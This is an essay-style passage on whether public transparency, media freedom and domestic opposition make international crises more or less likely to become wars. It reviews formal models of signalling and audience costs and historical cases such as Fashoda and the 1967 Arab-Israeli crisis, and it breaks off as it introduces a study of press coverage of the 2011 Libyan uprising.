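# Whether public transparency and free media make international crises worse

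## What is meant by transparency in a crisis

A government can threaten a rival in the newspapers or in a sealed letter delivered by an ambassador. The letter reaches only a handful of ministers, who can consider it, reply or give way without anyone else finding out. A threat in the newspapers also reaches the voters, opposition parties, generals and allies of both countries, so both governments have to act in front of them. Scholars and statesmen have argued for more than two centuries over whether this larger audience makes war more or less likely.

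The argument matters most in an international crisis, a confrontation between states in which both see a serious chance of war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example. ICPSR's *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a data archive's description of a leading crisis dataset, formally defines a crisis as a situation in which hostile dealings between adversaries intensify, with a high probability of military hostilities, and challenge the structure of the international system. The project's *Version 16* lists 512 such crises between 1918 and 2021. Its definition is a little broader than the everyday one because it includes cases in which one government believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. There were 109 of these before 1995.

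### What openness might cure

Resolve is a state's willingness to fight rather than concede, and governments are bad at judging it in each other. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War damages both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states can fail to find it partly because each government alone knows how hard it would fight and has good reasons to misstate it. A government may exaggerate its resolve to win concessions or scare off later challengers, or conceal it to keep the chance of a successful first strike or avoid looking like the aggressor. Asking the other side directly does not help. Suppose state A would seize less territory whenever state B announced that it would fight. B would then do best to make that announcement whether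 or not it meant it, and A, knowing this, would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, as long as statements carry no penalty and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is unchanged.

The July 1914 crisis shows the problem. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria because he feared that German Social Democrats and the British public would see Germany as the aggressor. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need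 for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder. Governments hide their strength for similar reasons. In 1904 Russia refused Japan serious concessions because it believed it could hardly lose, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty.

A signal is a word or act by which a government tries to show a rival what it intends. According to Fearon, a rival has reason to believe a signal only if it carries a burden or risk that would deter a less resolved government from sending it. He lists five common kinds of these "costly signals": building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign land, and making announcements that will hurt the leader politically at home if they prove false. Newspapers matter to the last kind because audience costs (the domestic political penalty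 for making a public threat and then backing down) require an audience. Mobilization is convincing because it brings war closer, and Fearon allows that costly signals can raise the risk of war instead of lowering it.

Noise is any statement or report that a rival may mistake for official policy, such as a senator's speech or an editorial in a paper that foreigners wrongly believe represents the ministry's views. A newspaper that carries an official threat probably carries some noise as well.

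### Four things under one word

People argued about transparency in crises before the word was common. Fluck (2025) reports in *‘No appearance, always reality’* that writers rarely used it before the 1970s. Since then, they have used it for at least four things without distinguishing them, though each can vary separately.

Public transparency is a condition in which anyone, at home or abroad, can see a government's debates, intentions and capabilities. Some scholars define it more narrowly. Florini (1998), in *End of Secrecy*, defines it as deliberately revealing one's actions, and secrecy as deliberately hiding them. This excludes leaked cables and satellite photographs, which expose a government against its will but which a rival will still study. The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord measured only how much information is available, not how anyone interprets it, using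 indicators such as the number of political parties and the frequency of official data releases. Fluck and McCarthy (2016), in *The Concept of Transparency in International Relations*, object that information nobody understands is merely a flow of information. This seems right as a point about the word, but a definition that includes correct understanding assumes that transparency prevents misunderstanding, which is most of what the two sides of the debate disagree about. Finel and Lord's definition is therefore safer for testing that claim.

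Private disclosure is information that one government gives to another, or to an inspector, without publishing it. Much of arms control relies on it. Under the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes, Florini notes, only governments see the results of verification. By contrast, anybody can read the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, in which states report their imports and exports of tanks, missiles and warships. About 90 countries a year were reporting in the late 1990s, and the register revealed a Russian shipment of missile equipment to Iran in 1994. People commonly call both arrangements transparency, though only the register is public, like the threat in the newspaper. Even careful definitions can miss this difference. *Defense Transparency* (Lindsay 2011) uses a definition from a University of California conference, which says that a transparent state keeps other states informed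 about its forces and its plans for them, believably, promptly and fully enough for them to check what they learn against its declared aims. Lindsay concedes that this definition does not separate public disclosure from private, and adds that private disclosure may be more credible because it is private.

Media freedom is the degree to which news outlets can report and criticise without censorship or reprisal. It tends to accompany public transparency. Lindsay cites a cross-national study in which perceptions of transparency were more closely related to telecommunications and a free press than to whether a country was a democracy. But a country can have both a free press and a secretive government. Britain had elections and a combative press for generations, yet Florini judges that until 1998 it was more opaque than many governments with weaker liberal credentials, because the Official Secrets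 Act kept so much from the public. Newspapers could criticise a minister's policy freely but could have more trouble finding out what it was.

The amount of coverage a dispute receives is another separate quantity. A government that controls its newspapers can fill them with a border quarrel for weeks, while a free press may ignore the same quarrel if readers aren't interested. Counting headlines therefore doesn't measure press freedom, nor does an index of press freedom show how many people heard a particular threat. Some of these distinctions appear in the literature. *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency* (Finel and Lord 2000), a collection of essays, has separate chapters on press freedom and domestic political competition. In the wider debate, however, scholars regularly use evidence about one of the four things to support a claim about another.

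### Onset and escalation

Openness may also have one effect on whether disputes start and another on how they develop. Most statistical work on the question uses the militarized interstate dispute, which consists of one or more incidents in which a state explicitly threatens, displays or uses force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers these disputes from 1816 to 2014. Onset is the beginning of a dispute, and escalation is the move to a higher level of threat or force once it has begun. Escalation can be gradual, since repeated uses of force can add up to a war even if no single incident counts as one.

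The rate at which open states enter disputes and the rate at which those disputes escalate mean little separately, because openness can affect which quarrels become disputes. Suppose openness lets two governments see early on that a quarrel is not worth a fight, and they settle it before it becomes a dispute. The disputes that do arise between open states will then be the stubborn ones, in which both sides mean what they say. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find that open states escalate rather often, and may blame openness for it. The opposite error is also possible. If a free press encourages governments to make empty threats over trifles, open states will have many disputes of which hardly any lead to fighting, and their record on escalation will look excellent.

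Iakhnis and James (2019) observe that there are good explanations for why some crises escalate to war, but far less research on where crises come from. They assembled 86 "near crises" so that others could study this earlier stage. In a near crisis, a government perceives a threat but not the heightened likelihood of military hostilities that would make it a crisis.

Escalation is hard to measure. The University of Alabama (2023) conflict data record the highest militarized action that any state took in a confrontation, but according to the codebook the scale is not ordinal, so a higher number need not mean a graver act. Severity also varies with the choice of dataset. *Dyadic Processes and International Crises* (Hewitt 2003) compared pairs of states in crisis with pairs in militarized disputes, and found that conflicts which qualify as both are significantly more severe than the rest. An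 audit of the dispute data recommended major changes to 234 disputes and minor ones to 1,009. The corrections did not overturn the accepted findings about onset, but they substantially altered, and in some cases reversed, the results of three recent studies of escalation, duration and reciprocation. These details come from what appears to be a copy of the audit's abstract in the online encyclopaedia Knowledge (XXG). If the copy is accurate, statistical claims about openness and escalation deserve more suspicion than claims about openness and onset.

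### The hope in openness

The belief that openness brings peace took its modern form in the eighteenth century. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that if a war requires citizens' consent, they will think hard before agreeing, because they will have to pay for it and fight in it. Later scholars saw this as an early version of the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, focused more directly on secrecy. He blamed the warlike habits of European foreign ministries on a lack of scrutiny, and according to Fluck and McCarthy, his remedy was to inform the public rather than preach at ministers. Both arguments assume that a public that knows what is going on will prefer peace.

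The First World War turned the idea into a political programme. Many people blamed the war on secret treaties, and on 8 January 1918 Woodrow Wilson presented Congress with a peace plan, the Fourteen Points, that addressed this complaint first. Its first point called for open covenants of peace, openly arrived at, after which diplomacy would proceed "always frankly and in the public view". Wilson drew the plan's details from reports by about 150 political and social scientists, according to the National Archives' *President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points (1918)*. Leon Trotsky had also promised an end to secret diplomacy on behalf of the new Bolshevik government. *Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points, 1918*, a page from SHAFR, the society of American diplomatic historians, attributes the timing of Wilson's speech partly to his need to keep Lenin's programme from eclipsing his own.

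Wilson meant something milder than he said. Later that year two journalists, Cobb and Lippmann, compiled a commentary on the points for his adviser Colonel House. They took the purpose to be a ban on secret treaties and understandings. They wrote that "openly arrived at" need cause no difficulty, because the president had already told the Senate that he did not mean to exclude confidential negotiation on delicate matters. In the terms above, Wilson wanted the results of diplomacy to be public and was content for much of the bargaining to stay private. Few people remembered this qualification, and by November 1920 The Harvard Crimson (1920) was calling the slogan obsolete and complaining that "old school diplomats" had taken control of the Council of the League of Nations.

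Governments in the 1920s had little interest in inspection, let alone publicity. Florini writes that American and British officials avoided the more intrusive checks on German disarmament, partly because they thought such checks would cause more friction than they prevented. By the 1990s the same two countries were ready to go to war to force inspectors into Iraq. The Cold War had ended, democracy was spreading, cable news ran around the clock, and private companies were preparing to sell satellite pictures as good as those once available only to intelligence services. The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* described transparency as a buzzword among international relations experts, one that reassuringly suggests that abundant information makes peace more likely. Stephen Van Evera, a scholar of the causes of war, claimed in 1999 that "anything that makes the world more transparent will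 reduce the risk of war" (quoted in Lindsay).

Even Florini, a strong advocate of transparency, warned that it reveals behaviour and not intent, and that where states do not share norms it will aggravate conflict by removing a useful ambiguity. Her example was Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal, which she thought the world might do better to ignore. She also thought the Soviet Union had been rational to reject President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual overflights, since it feared that the Americans would use the pictures to pick targets. Officials remained enthusiastic about transparency despite such doubts. In 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, named unequal access to information as one of the leading causes of conflict between states. A year later, Lindsay found Washington and Beijing deadlocked, because the Americans said they needed more transparency before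 they could trust China, while the Chinese said they needed more trust before they could be transparent.

Scholars of the subject hold one of three positions. One camp argues that openness calms crises because it lets rivals see what each wants and would fight for, and makes bluffing riskier. Another says openness makes crises worse because it spreads hostile statements, makes official signals harder to pick out, and leaves leaders no way to back down quietly. The best-known work in this second camp is Finel and Lord's study of seven crises. A third camp wants selective openness, in which governments show each other or an inspector whatever prevents a miscalculation but keep the bargaining itself out of the press.

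## The case that openness keeps crises from turning into wars

People who think openness helps prevent wars cite different mechanisms. Some cite public threats, which a leader cannot drop without political damage at home. Others cite opposition parties that expose a bluff, newspapers that tell voters what the government is doing, or the difficulty of planning aggression secretly in a country where officials talk. These mechanisms need different kinds of openness, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

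### Threats that are costly to abandon

The best-known argument comes from Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow for as long as the public confrontation goes on. Neither leader knows at the start how the other weighs war against a settlement, but each can learn from what the other does as these costs rise. A leader who would never fight has good reason to back down early, while the costs are still low, so one who is still escalating after several weeks is more likely to be willing to fight.

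In Fearon's model, publicly observable strength and interests have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both governments could see them beforehand and went ahead anyway. This departs from the conventional wisdom, as Fearon describes it in a companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, that a military threat works better the more the balance of power or interests favours the state making it. In the model, the side whose leader would suffer more at home for retreating is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expects that side to be the democracy. He concludes that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, and that this may ease the suspicion that arises between democracies when each one's defences look like a threat to the other.

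A small example shows how audience costs can make a threat more credible to the government receiving it. Suppose state B thinks there is a 0.4 chance that state A is resolved, and a resolved A always makes a threat. If an unresolved A bluffs half the time, B will hear a threat with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. After hearing one, B should raise its estimate that A is resolved from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. Now suppose audience costs make bluffing so dangerous that an unresolved A bluffs only one time in ten. The same threat then raises B's estimate to 0.4/0.46, or 0.87.

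That difference could easily change B's decision. If the dispute is over an island that B holds, B loses it by conceding, keeps it by resisting a bluff, and gets a war by resisting a genuine threat. At a 0.57 probability that the threat is genuine, resisting is the better choice if B's expected net loss from war is less than three-quarters of the island's value. At 0.87, that loss would have to be less than 15 percent of the island's value.

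Higher audience costs do not necessarily mean fewer wars. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, analyses a simpler game with the same structure as the island example, in which A incurs an audience cost if it makes a threat, meets resistance and backs down. Raising this cost makes B less willing to resist. It also makes more of A's threats genuine, because some leaders who would have backed down now prefer war to humiliation. The table applies Schultz's formulas to a case in which A's loss from war is equally likely to be anything from zero to five times the value of the prize, and B's anything from zero to the value of the prize.

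| Audience cost (value of the prize = 1) | Chance that A would really fight | Chance that B resists a threat | Overall chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 4.5 | 90% | 11% | 10% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, B resists just often enough that the boldest bluffer gains nothing by bluffing. That rate is 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the audience cost. As audience costs rise from a low level, war becomes more common, and it becomes rarer only when they are already high. Schultz suggests that this rise and fall may explain why studies of whether democracies fight less overall have disagreed so much.

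Direct transparency does much better in the game. If B can see how A values war, A has no use for a bluff and B never resists a genuine threat, so the chance of war is zero. Schultz does not offer this as a realistic prediction, but it gives some support to an argument by Eric Siegel that he summarizes. Siegel argues that a free press can show foreign governments a state's military strength, its policy preferences and the extent of opposition at home, so the dangerous uncertainty may never arise. This is a better argument for openness than audience costs, at least if the aim is fewer wars and not just more believable threats.

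It is also unclear why voters would punish a leader for bluffing, since bluffing can be good strategy, as Schultz points out with the example of poker. Fearon's answer was that voters care about national honour. Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, argues that voters are more calculating. They treat the outcome of a crisis as evidence of a leader's ability, and a broken commitment suggests that the leader expected to do badly. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, objects that in Smith's model no leader who expects to back down ever makes a threat. The punishment therefore never happens, and Smith has to assume how voters would react if a leader did back down. Slantchev adds that the public in a crisis usually agitates against escalation rather than for a harder line, which makes a leader's threats less believable. *Audience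 Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes two fervid debates, still going on, about whether leaders incur audience costs at all and how anyone could tell.

### Opposition parties and bluffs

Schultz (1998), *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, describes a mechanism that relies less on angry voters. In the model, one of the two states has a government and an opposition party, and each party publicly declares whether it supports using force. The rival state revises its beliefs after each declaration. Voters later judge both parties by the outcome.

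The opposition's support for a threat is informative because the opposition has no wish to help the government. It stands to gain by speaking against a bluff that is likely to fail, but it would probably lose votes by objecting when the public supports the war and the threat is likely to succeed. If the opposition supports the threat, the rival can therefore infer that the opposition does not expect the government to be embarrassed. If the opposition objects, the rival learns that the government may lack the backing to carry out the threat.

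To continue the example, suppose that after hearing A's threat, B puts the chance that A is resolved at 0.57, and that A's opposition supports nine in ten genuine threats but only three in ten bluffs. B's estimate then rises to 0.80 if the opposition supports this threat and falls to 0.16 if it objects. A government that knows this will make few threats that it expects the opposition to object to. Open political competition therefore leads governments to make fewer threats, but the threats they make are more effective.

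This works only if the opposition speaks in public. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* also models how domestic opposition can reveal a government's private information to a foreign rival, and argues that the message is credible because democratic competition is public. It opens with a complaint about the Labour Party's speeches during the Suez crisis of 1956. In these models, a speech that exposes a bluff may also prevent a war that neither side wanted, although ministers in the middle of a confrontation rarely see such speeches as helping to keep the peace.

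Schultz's 1999 article tests whether democratic institutions inform rivals in this way or simply constrain leaders. According to the constraint theory, which follows Kant, leaders who answer to voters want war less on average. A rival who knows this should doubt a democracy's threats and resist them more often. If democratic institutions mainly provide information, democracies bluff less, so rivals should resist their threats less often. Schultz looked at how the targets of threats reacted, because the two theories' predictions about war overlap and counting wars could not settle the question.

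Schultz examined 1,654 militarized disputes between 1816 and 1980 to see whether each target responded to the initiator with any military action. Outside the two world wars, targets were less likely to do so when the initiator was a democracy. In a typical dispute over policy between neighbouring minor powers, the estimated probability of a military response was 43 percent if the initiator was not a democracy and 34 percent if it was. For a minor power, being a democracy lowered that probability about as much as being a major power would have. The pattern held both during the Cold War and in the century before the First World War, and it did not depend on whether the target was also a democracy. When disputes from the world wars were included, however, the estimated effect was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which Schultz could not fully explain.

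This is the best evidence for the optimists in the early literature, and it favours the information explanation over the constraint one, although Schultz notes that both could operate together. The main rival explanation is that democratic leaders pick on countries that are unlikely to fight back, perhaps because they want an easy victory to show the voters. To check this, Schultz controlled for each target's general tendency to respond, in effect testing whether the same country gave way more readily to democracies than to other states. The estimated effect shrank from 0.40 to 0.28 in his statistical model. He calls this change modest, and it is not statistically significant. Still, a fall of 30 percent means that the choice of targets could explain some of the original effect, and the check cannot detect a democracy that waits until a particular target is weak.

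The test also does not isolate openness. Schultz measured democracy, and a study he cites by Van Belle and Oneal found that an indicator of press freedom agreed with a standard indicator of democracy in 86 percent of country-years between 1950 and 1992. The disputes therefore cannot show whether elections, opposition parties or newspapers were responsible. A target may also take no military action without having settled the quarrel. Errors in the dispute data further limit how much can be concluded from a nine-point difference.

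### Informing the public

Schultz's 1998 model assumes that voters hold the opposition responsible for the position it took. Slantchev doubts this, because the opposition had no part in making the policy. Without that assumption, the opposition will say whatever helps it win office.

In Slantchev's own model, the leader and the opposition know whether a policy is good or bad, but voters do not. If the leader continues the policy, the opposition endorses or attacks it, and the leader can repress an opposition that attacks. When the leader would lose little by repressing, the opposition endorses everything and voters learn nothing. When the leader would lose too much to repress at all, as in a democracy, the opposition can say anything, so voters have no reason to believe it and again learn nothing. Criticism is fully informative only when the loss is large enough to deter a leader with a bad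 policy from repressing but small enough that a leader with a good policy still would. That range is narrow. In Slantchev's numerical example, the loss has to be between about 0.66 and 0.73 on a scale from zero to one.

Journalists are not running for office, so a free press can give voters information that does not depend on the claims of politicians. Slantchev's model allows the press to make mistakes and to lean towards one side. As long as it reports correctly more often than not, voters in a democracy can punish leaders for some of the policies that they would have rejected had they known the facts. The model implies that leaders' threats should be more credible in democracies that protect their journalists better. It leaves out the foreign state, though, so it explains how a public might come to punish a leader but does not show that a rival would notice.

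Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that a leader who controls the press gains room for manoeuvre at home but finds it harder to persuade anyone abroad that retreat is impossible. Foreign governments know that voters may never find out if a bluff fails. A free press only helps, however, if it has independent information to report. Most citizens know little about events abroad, and journalists get much of their foreign news from the government itself.

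Baum and Potter (2015) argue in *Looking for Democratic Constraint*, the opening chapter of a book on how publics influence foreign policy, that press freedom is not enough for voters to restrain their leaders. Nearly all democracies have a free press, they point out, so press freedom by itself cannot explain why some democratic leaders seem much more constrained than others. Voters need a strong and independent political opposition that speaks up when a leader blunders, and mass media accessible enough to carry its warnings to the public. Each condition is of little use without the other, because a government does not fear an opposition that cannot reach voters, and a widely available press with no serious opposition to quote will mostly repeat the official line.

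They measure opposition mainly by the number of political parties. More parties usually mean more people with a motive to blow the whistle, and research they cite finds that multiparty systems have more policy-oriented news coverage and better-informed citizens. The measure has obvious weaknesses, some of which they concede. In a very fragmented system, voters may not know whom to blame, and a small party that hopes to join the next coalition may prefer to keep quiet. *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, their separate statistical test, finds that leaders in countries with both attributes have more success with their threats, and that the conflicts these leaders start provoke fewer military responses. This fits Schultz's result and helps narrow down which democracies might be producing it.

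### What silence can prove

The arguments so far concern threats. A government that wants to reassure a rival has to show that its friendly words are sincere, since a hostile government would use them too. In *Costly Concealment*, a formal model published in *International Organization*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue that keeping up a friendly appearance is harder for a hostile government than it looks. Ministers, soldiers and diplomats have to talk to one another to plan and carry out an exploitative policy, and outsiders may pick up some of that talk and punish the state for it. The government can reduce the risk by monitoring its officials and restricting who may discuss what, but officials who cannot consult each other tend to produce worse policy.

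A government with a hostile plan must choose between preparing it well, which risks a leak, and hiding it better, which risks failure. A government with no such plan does not face this choice. So the harder it is for a state to conceal its policymaking, the more its rivals can learn from seeing no signs of hostility.

As a rough illustration, suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hostile. A hostile plan would have a 60% chance of leaking within a year if the state were open, and a 10% chance if it were closed. After a year without leaks, the rival should put the chance of hostility at 29% for the open state and 47% for the closed one. This arithmetic leaves out the model's central decision, which is how much a hostile government will spend on secrecy and how much it will let that secrecy damage its own plans.

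This argument does not depend on audience costs or an angry public. It can hold even without a free press, as long as officials are indiscreet and somebody abroad is listening. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate it with Germany's attempts at reassurance in July 1914. The case also suggests limits to how far silence can be trusted. A foreign government that took the German chancellor's outward moderation at face value would have been wrong, and leaks have little time to correct such a mistake in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

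### The Iraq objection

Free media can also spread a government's falsehoods. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments told their publics that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Much of the press repeated the claim, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Openness failed to keep these governments honest about the case for war, even though both countries had long traditions of press freedom.

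Potter and Baum review research that helps explain why. According to the "indexing" theory of news, journalists match the range of opinion in their foreign coverage to that among leading politicians, so when the politicians agree, the coverage does too. The press is least likely to contradict a government early in a conflict, when citizens know least and are readiest to rally behind their leaders. This timing damages the argument that openness keeps crises from turning into wars, because although reporters may well expose a false claim eventually, a war can start before they do.

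Optimists can reply that their better theories never said a free press would be enough. Baum and Potter's theory also requires an opposition that blows the whistle, and on Iraq much of the opposition did not. Leading Democrats in Congress voted in October 2002 to authorize the use of force, and Britain's Conservative opposition supported the war. The indexing theory predicts credulous coverage in those circumstances. The trouble also came partly from secrecy. The governments' evidence was mostly classified intelligence, which journalists could report but could not inspect. Because Iraq was a case of media freedom without much public transparency, it counts more heavily against media freedom than against transparency. This reply is fair, but it limits the optimists' case, because governments in almost any crisis will base part of their argument on secret intelligence.

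British opinion is harder to fit into the reply, because British voters were not persuaded. In February 2003, the month of the country's largest public demonstration up to then, 29 percent supported an attack on Iraq and 52 percent opposed it, according to figures in Baum and Potter's chapter. Tony Blair still sent 45,000 troops. Canada and France, whose governments also faced strong public opposition to the war, stayed out and gave that opposition as a main reason. Baum and Potter attribute such differences to how well each country's institutions carry information from leaders to citizens. That may be right on average, but the cases do not fit it neatly. Italy, which has many parties, sent forces at first and withdrew them only later, as did Spain. In Britain, the public's opposition was well known, but voters had no major party ready to punish Blair for ignoring it.

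Openness may also have misled Saddam Hussein. Slantchev wonders how much Saddam believed the American threat to invade, given domestic opposition to using force, the reluctance or hostility of several American allies, and a decade in which Washington had preferred sanctions to war. According to Schultz's theory, Saddam should have paid attention to the Democrats who voted to authorize force, since they had the most to gain from opposing a bluff. Newspapers reported both those votes and the protest marches, and if Slantchev's suspicion is right, Saddam gave too much weight to the marches.

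## The case that openness adds noise and amplifies hostility

Saddam Hussein misread American politics before the Gulf War of 1991. In *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, a 2001 essay, Lord recalls that Saddam could see that Congress and the American public gave rather weak support to President Bush's threat to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Saddam boasted that the United States did not have "the stomach" for a costly war. He was right that support was weak, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it about Bush.

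Lord and her co-author Bernard Finel think openness regularly produces mistakes of this kind. They contrast the hopeful view of transparency, that a government makes fewer mistakes about a rival when it sees more of it, with the view that much of what it sees is noise. Parties, parliaments and newspapers make many statements, but few are policy, and the angriest spread furthest. A government that follows all of them may understand its rival less well than one that receives a few formal notes.

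### Seven crises

For *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Finel and Lord chose seven crises in which neither side wanted war, though war came anyway in four. The crises range from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, and include the Fashoda crisis of 1898, the outbreak of the First World War and the Arab-Israeli crisis of 1967. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Finel and Lord could not tell whether transparency helped or hurt in 1914. In the other crises they found that it often made things worse, and in one case a lack of transparency seems to have let tensions ease.

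The selection rule makes the result more damaging to the optimists than one might expect from a count of seven. If governments stumble into wars because they misjudge each other, openness should help most in crises that neither side wants to end in war, because better information can do little when one side is set on fighting. Finel and Lord chose crises of the first kind, and the optimists' account still fared badly.

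Even so, it is hard to say how much transparency contributed to any one war. On 16 June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that had most angered the Americans. Congress declared war two days later, weeks before the news could cross the Atlantic. Both countries had elected legislatures and outspoken newspapers, but slow ships explain the timing at least as well as noise does. The crisis of 1914 involved hostile publicity as well as secrecy. The first demand in Austria-Hungary's ultimatum was that Serbia suppress publications that stirred up hatred of the monarchy.

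### Nasser reads the Israeli press

In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt sent troops into the Sinai desert, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June and won the war in six days. Outsiders could easily follow Israel's politics but not Egypt's. If openness makes a state easier to understand, Nasser should have understood Israel much better than Israel understood him.

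Finel and Lord argue that the noise of Israeli domestic politics instead overwhelmed Nasser. Press reports emphasized Israeli leaders' more belligerent statements, which made Israel look aggressive. Other reports focused on Israelis' divisions over what to do, which made it look hesitant. Together these impressions did more harm than either would have alone, because the first gave Nasser a reason to stand firm and the second suggested that he could do so safely. He assumed that he could draw out the crisis for political gain.

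Finel and Lord say Nasser had so much material to choose from that he could "see whatever he wanted and confirm existing misperceptions about Israeli intentions". Suppose one statement in ten from a country supports some mistaken belief about it. A foreign leader who holds that belief and sees five statements has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one that supports it. If he sees fifty, the chance is above 99 percent. The damage depends on whether he reads selectively, because a leader who weighed all fifty fairly would end up better informed than one who had only five.

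There are two reasons to doubt that noise was the main trouble in 1967. First, Israel had said publicly since 1957 that it would regard a closure of the straits as grounds for using force, and Nasser closed them anyway. He may have missed the warning amid the noise, or he may have understood it and gambled. Second, some of the worst information reached him in private. In mid-May, Soviet officials falsely told the Egyptians that Israel was massing troops against Syria.

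The case still fits poorly with Schultz's argument that domestic opposition helps a rival tell a bluff from a real threat. Israelis disagreed publicly about how to respond, but Israel fought anyway. Dissent may be a good guide to a government's resolve on average but still mislead a foreign leader in a particular crisis.

### Fashoda

Nasser, an autocrat, perhaps did not know how to discount what politicians and editors say in a democracy. The Fashoda crisis suggests that democratic governments can have the same problem. In July 1898 a small French expedition under Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the Upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. A much larger force under the British general Herbert Kitchener arrived in September and told him to leave. Britain and France were close to war over it for several weeks.

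Both countries had fairly transparent governments and free presses, and Finel and Lord think this may have left more room for misperception. Newspapers in each country "routinely reported unauthorized views", played up belligerent statements and gave less space to conciliatory ones. Lord writes that each side could clearly observe the bellicose rhetoric in the other's parliament and newspapers, and that this "only fanned the flames". In *Arguing about Empire*, a historical study of imperial rhetoric in the two countries, Thomas and Toye introduce the crisis with a complaint that nobody could open a newspaper without reading about war or the fear of war.

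Finel and Lord even say that without transparency the crisis might never have happened, or that the two governments would have settled it sooner and with less acrimony. The main policymakers stayed out of the public clamour and continued to communicate in secret, and France gave way. Finel and Lord call its retreat "a humiliating defeat" and think only France's willingness to accept it prevented a war.

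The policymakers' insulation from the press is a problem for this account. If the ministers who mattered did not get their view of the other side from newspapers, the newspapers cannot have misled them much. The press could still have done harm by making ministers afraid to concede in front of their own voters, but that mechanism is different from noise and needs its own evidence.

The French may also have learned something true from the public clamour. In October Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, publicly backed the Conservative government's stand. In Schultz's theory, that sort of endorsement makes a threat more believable. Britain had the stronger force on the spot and the stronger navy, and its leading politicians were united. French ministers who concluded from the British papers that Britain would fight were probably right. The belligerence made the crisis unpleasant,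 but it may also have helped to end it by convincing Paris that the alternative to backing down was war.

### How selective reporting changes the picture

Newspapers can make a country look much more hostile than it is without printing anything false. Suppose politicians, officials and generals in country A make 100 public statements about a dispute, of which 50 are hostile and 50 conciliatory. Newspapers print 90 percent of the hostile statements and 30 percent of the conciliatory ones. Readers in country B then see 45 hostile statements and 15 conciliatory ones, so 75 percent of what they read is hostile. The same printing rates distort other mixtures of statements by different amounts:

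| Hostile share of all statements | Hostile share in print |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 96% |

The last two rows matter in a bad crisis. If A's politicians begin to soften and the hostile share of their statements falls from 90 to 80 percent, the hostile share of what readers in B see falls by only about four points, a change they could easily miss.

The distortion can also compound. Suppose politicians in each country take their tone from what they read about the other. B's politicians read that 75 percent of A's statements are hostile and reply in the same proportion. A's newspapers filter those replies in the same way, so A's politicians read that 90 percent of B's statements are hostile. When they reply in that proportion, B's politicians read that 96 percent of A's statements are hostile. The quarrel has become bitter although neither side began with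 more hostile statements than friendly ones.

A reader who knows the printing rates can correct for the selection. Dividing the 45 hostile reports by 0.9 and the 15 conciliatory ones by 0.3 gives 50 of each, which is the true mixture. The argument that selective reporting inflames crises therefore holds only if readers do not know about the selection or misjudge its strength. In this example, the newspapers have tripled the ratio of hostile to conciliatory statements. A reader who thinks they have multiplied it by one and a half will estimate the hostile share at 67 percent, which is too high. One who thinks the factor is six will estimate it at 33 percent, and may dismiss a real threat as newspaper talk.

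Foreign ministries employ people to correct for selective reporting. Diplomats who have read the local papers for years have a fair idea which ones exaggerate and which ones reflect a minister's views. Ordinary readers have little reason to work this out. If so, selective reporting should mislead the public more than governments, and it should be most dangerous to a government when its leader trusts his own reading of the foreign press over his diplomats'.

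However, even an expert reader cannot recover what the newspapers left out. Suppose one of A's conciliatory statements was an offer to withdraw. At the rates in the example, there is a 70 percent chance that no newspaper printed it, and a reader in B who knows that rate still cannot work out what A offered. An ambassador could deliver the offer, so the omission does the most damage when the two governments have stopped talking.

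### What free and controlled newspapers leave out

The printing rates in the example are hypothetical, but there is good evidence that newspapers select what they report systematically, and that free and controlled newspapers do so differently. Baum and Zhukov, in *Filtering revolution* (2015), compared events in the Libyan uprising of 2011 with coverage in 2,252 newspapers from 113 countries. They collected all 213,406 articles that mentioned Libya from the first protests in Tunisia, in December 2010, to the days after Colonel Gaddafi's death the following October.

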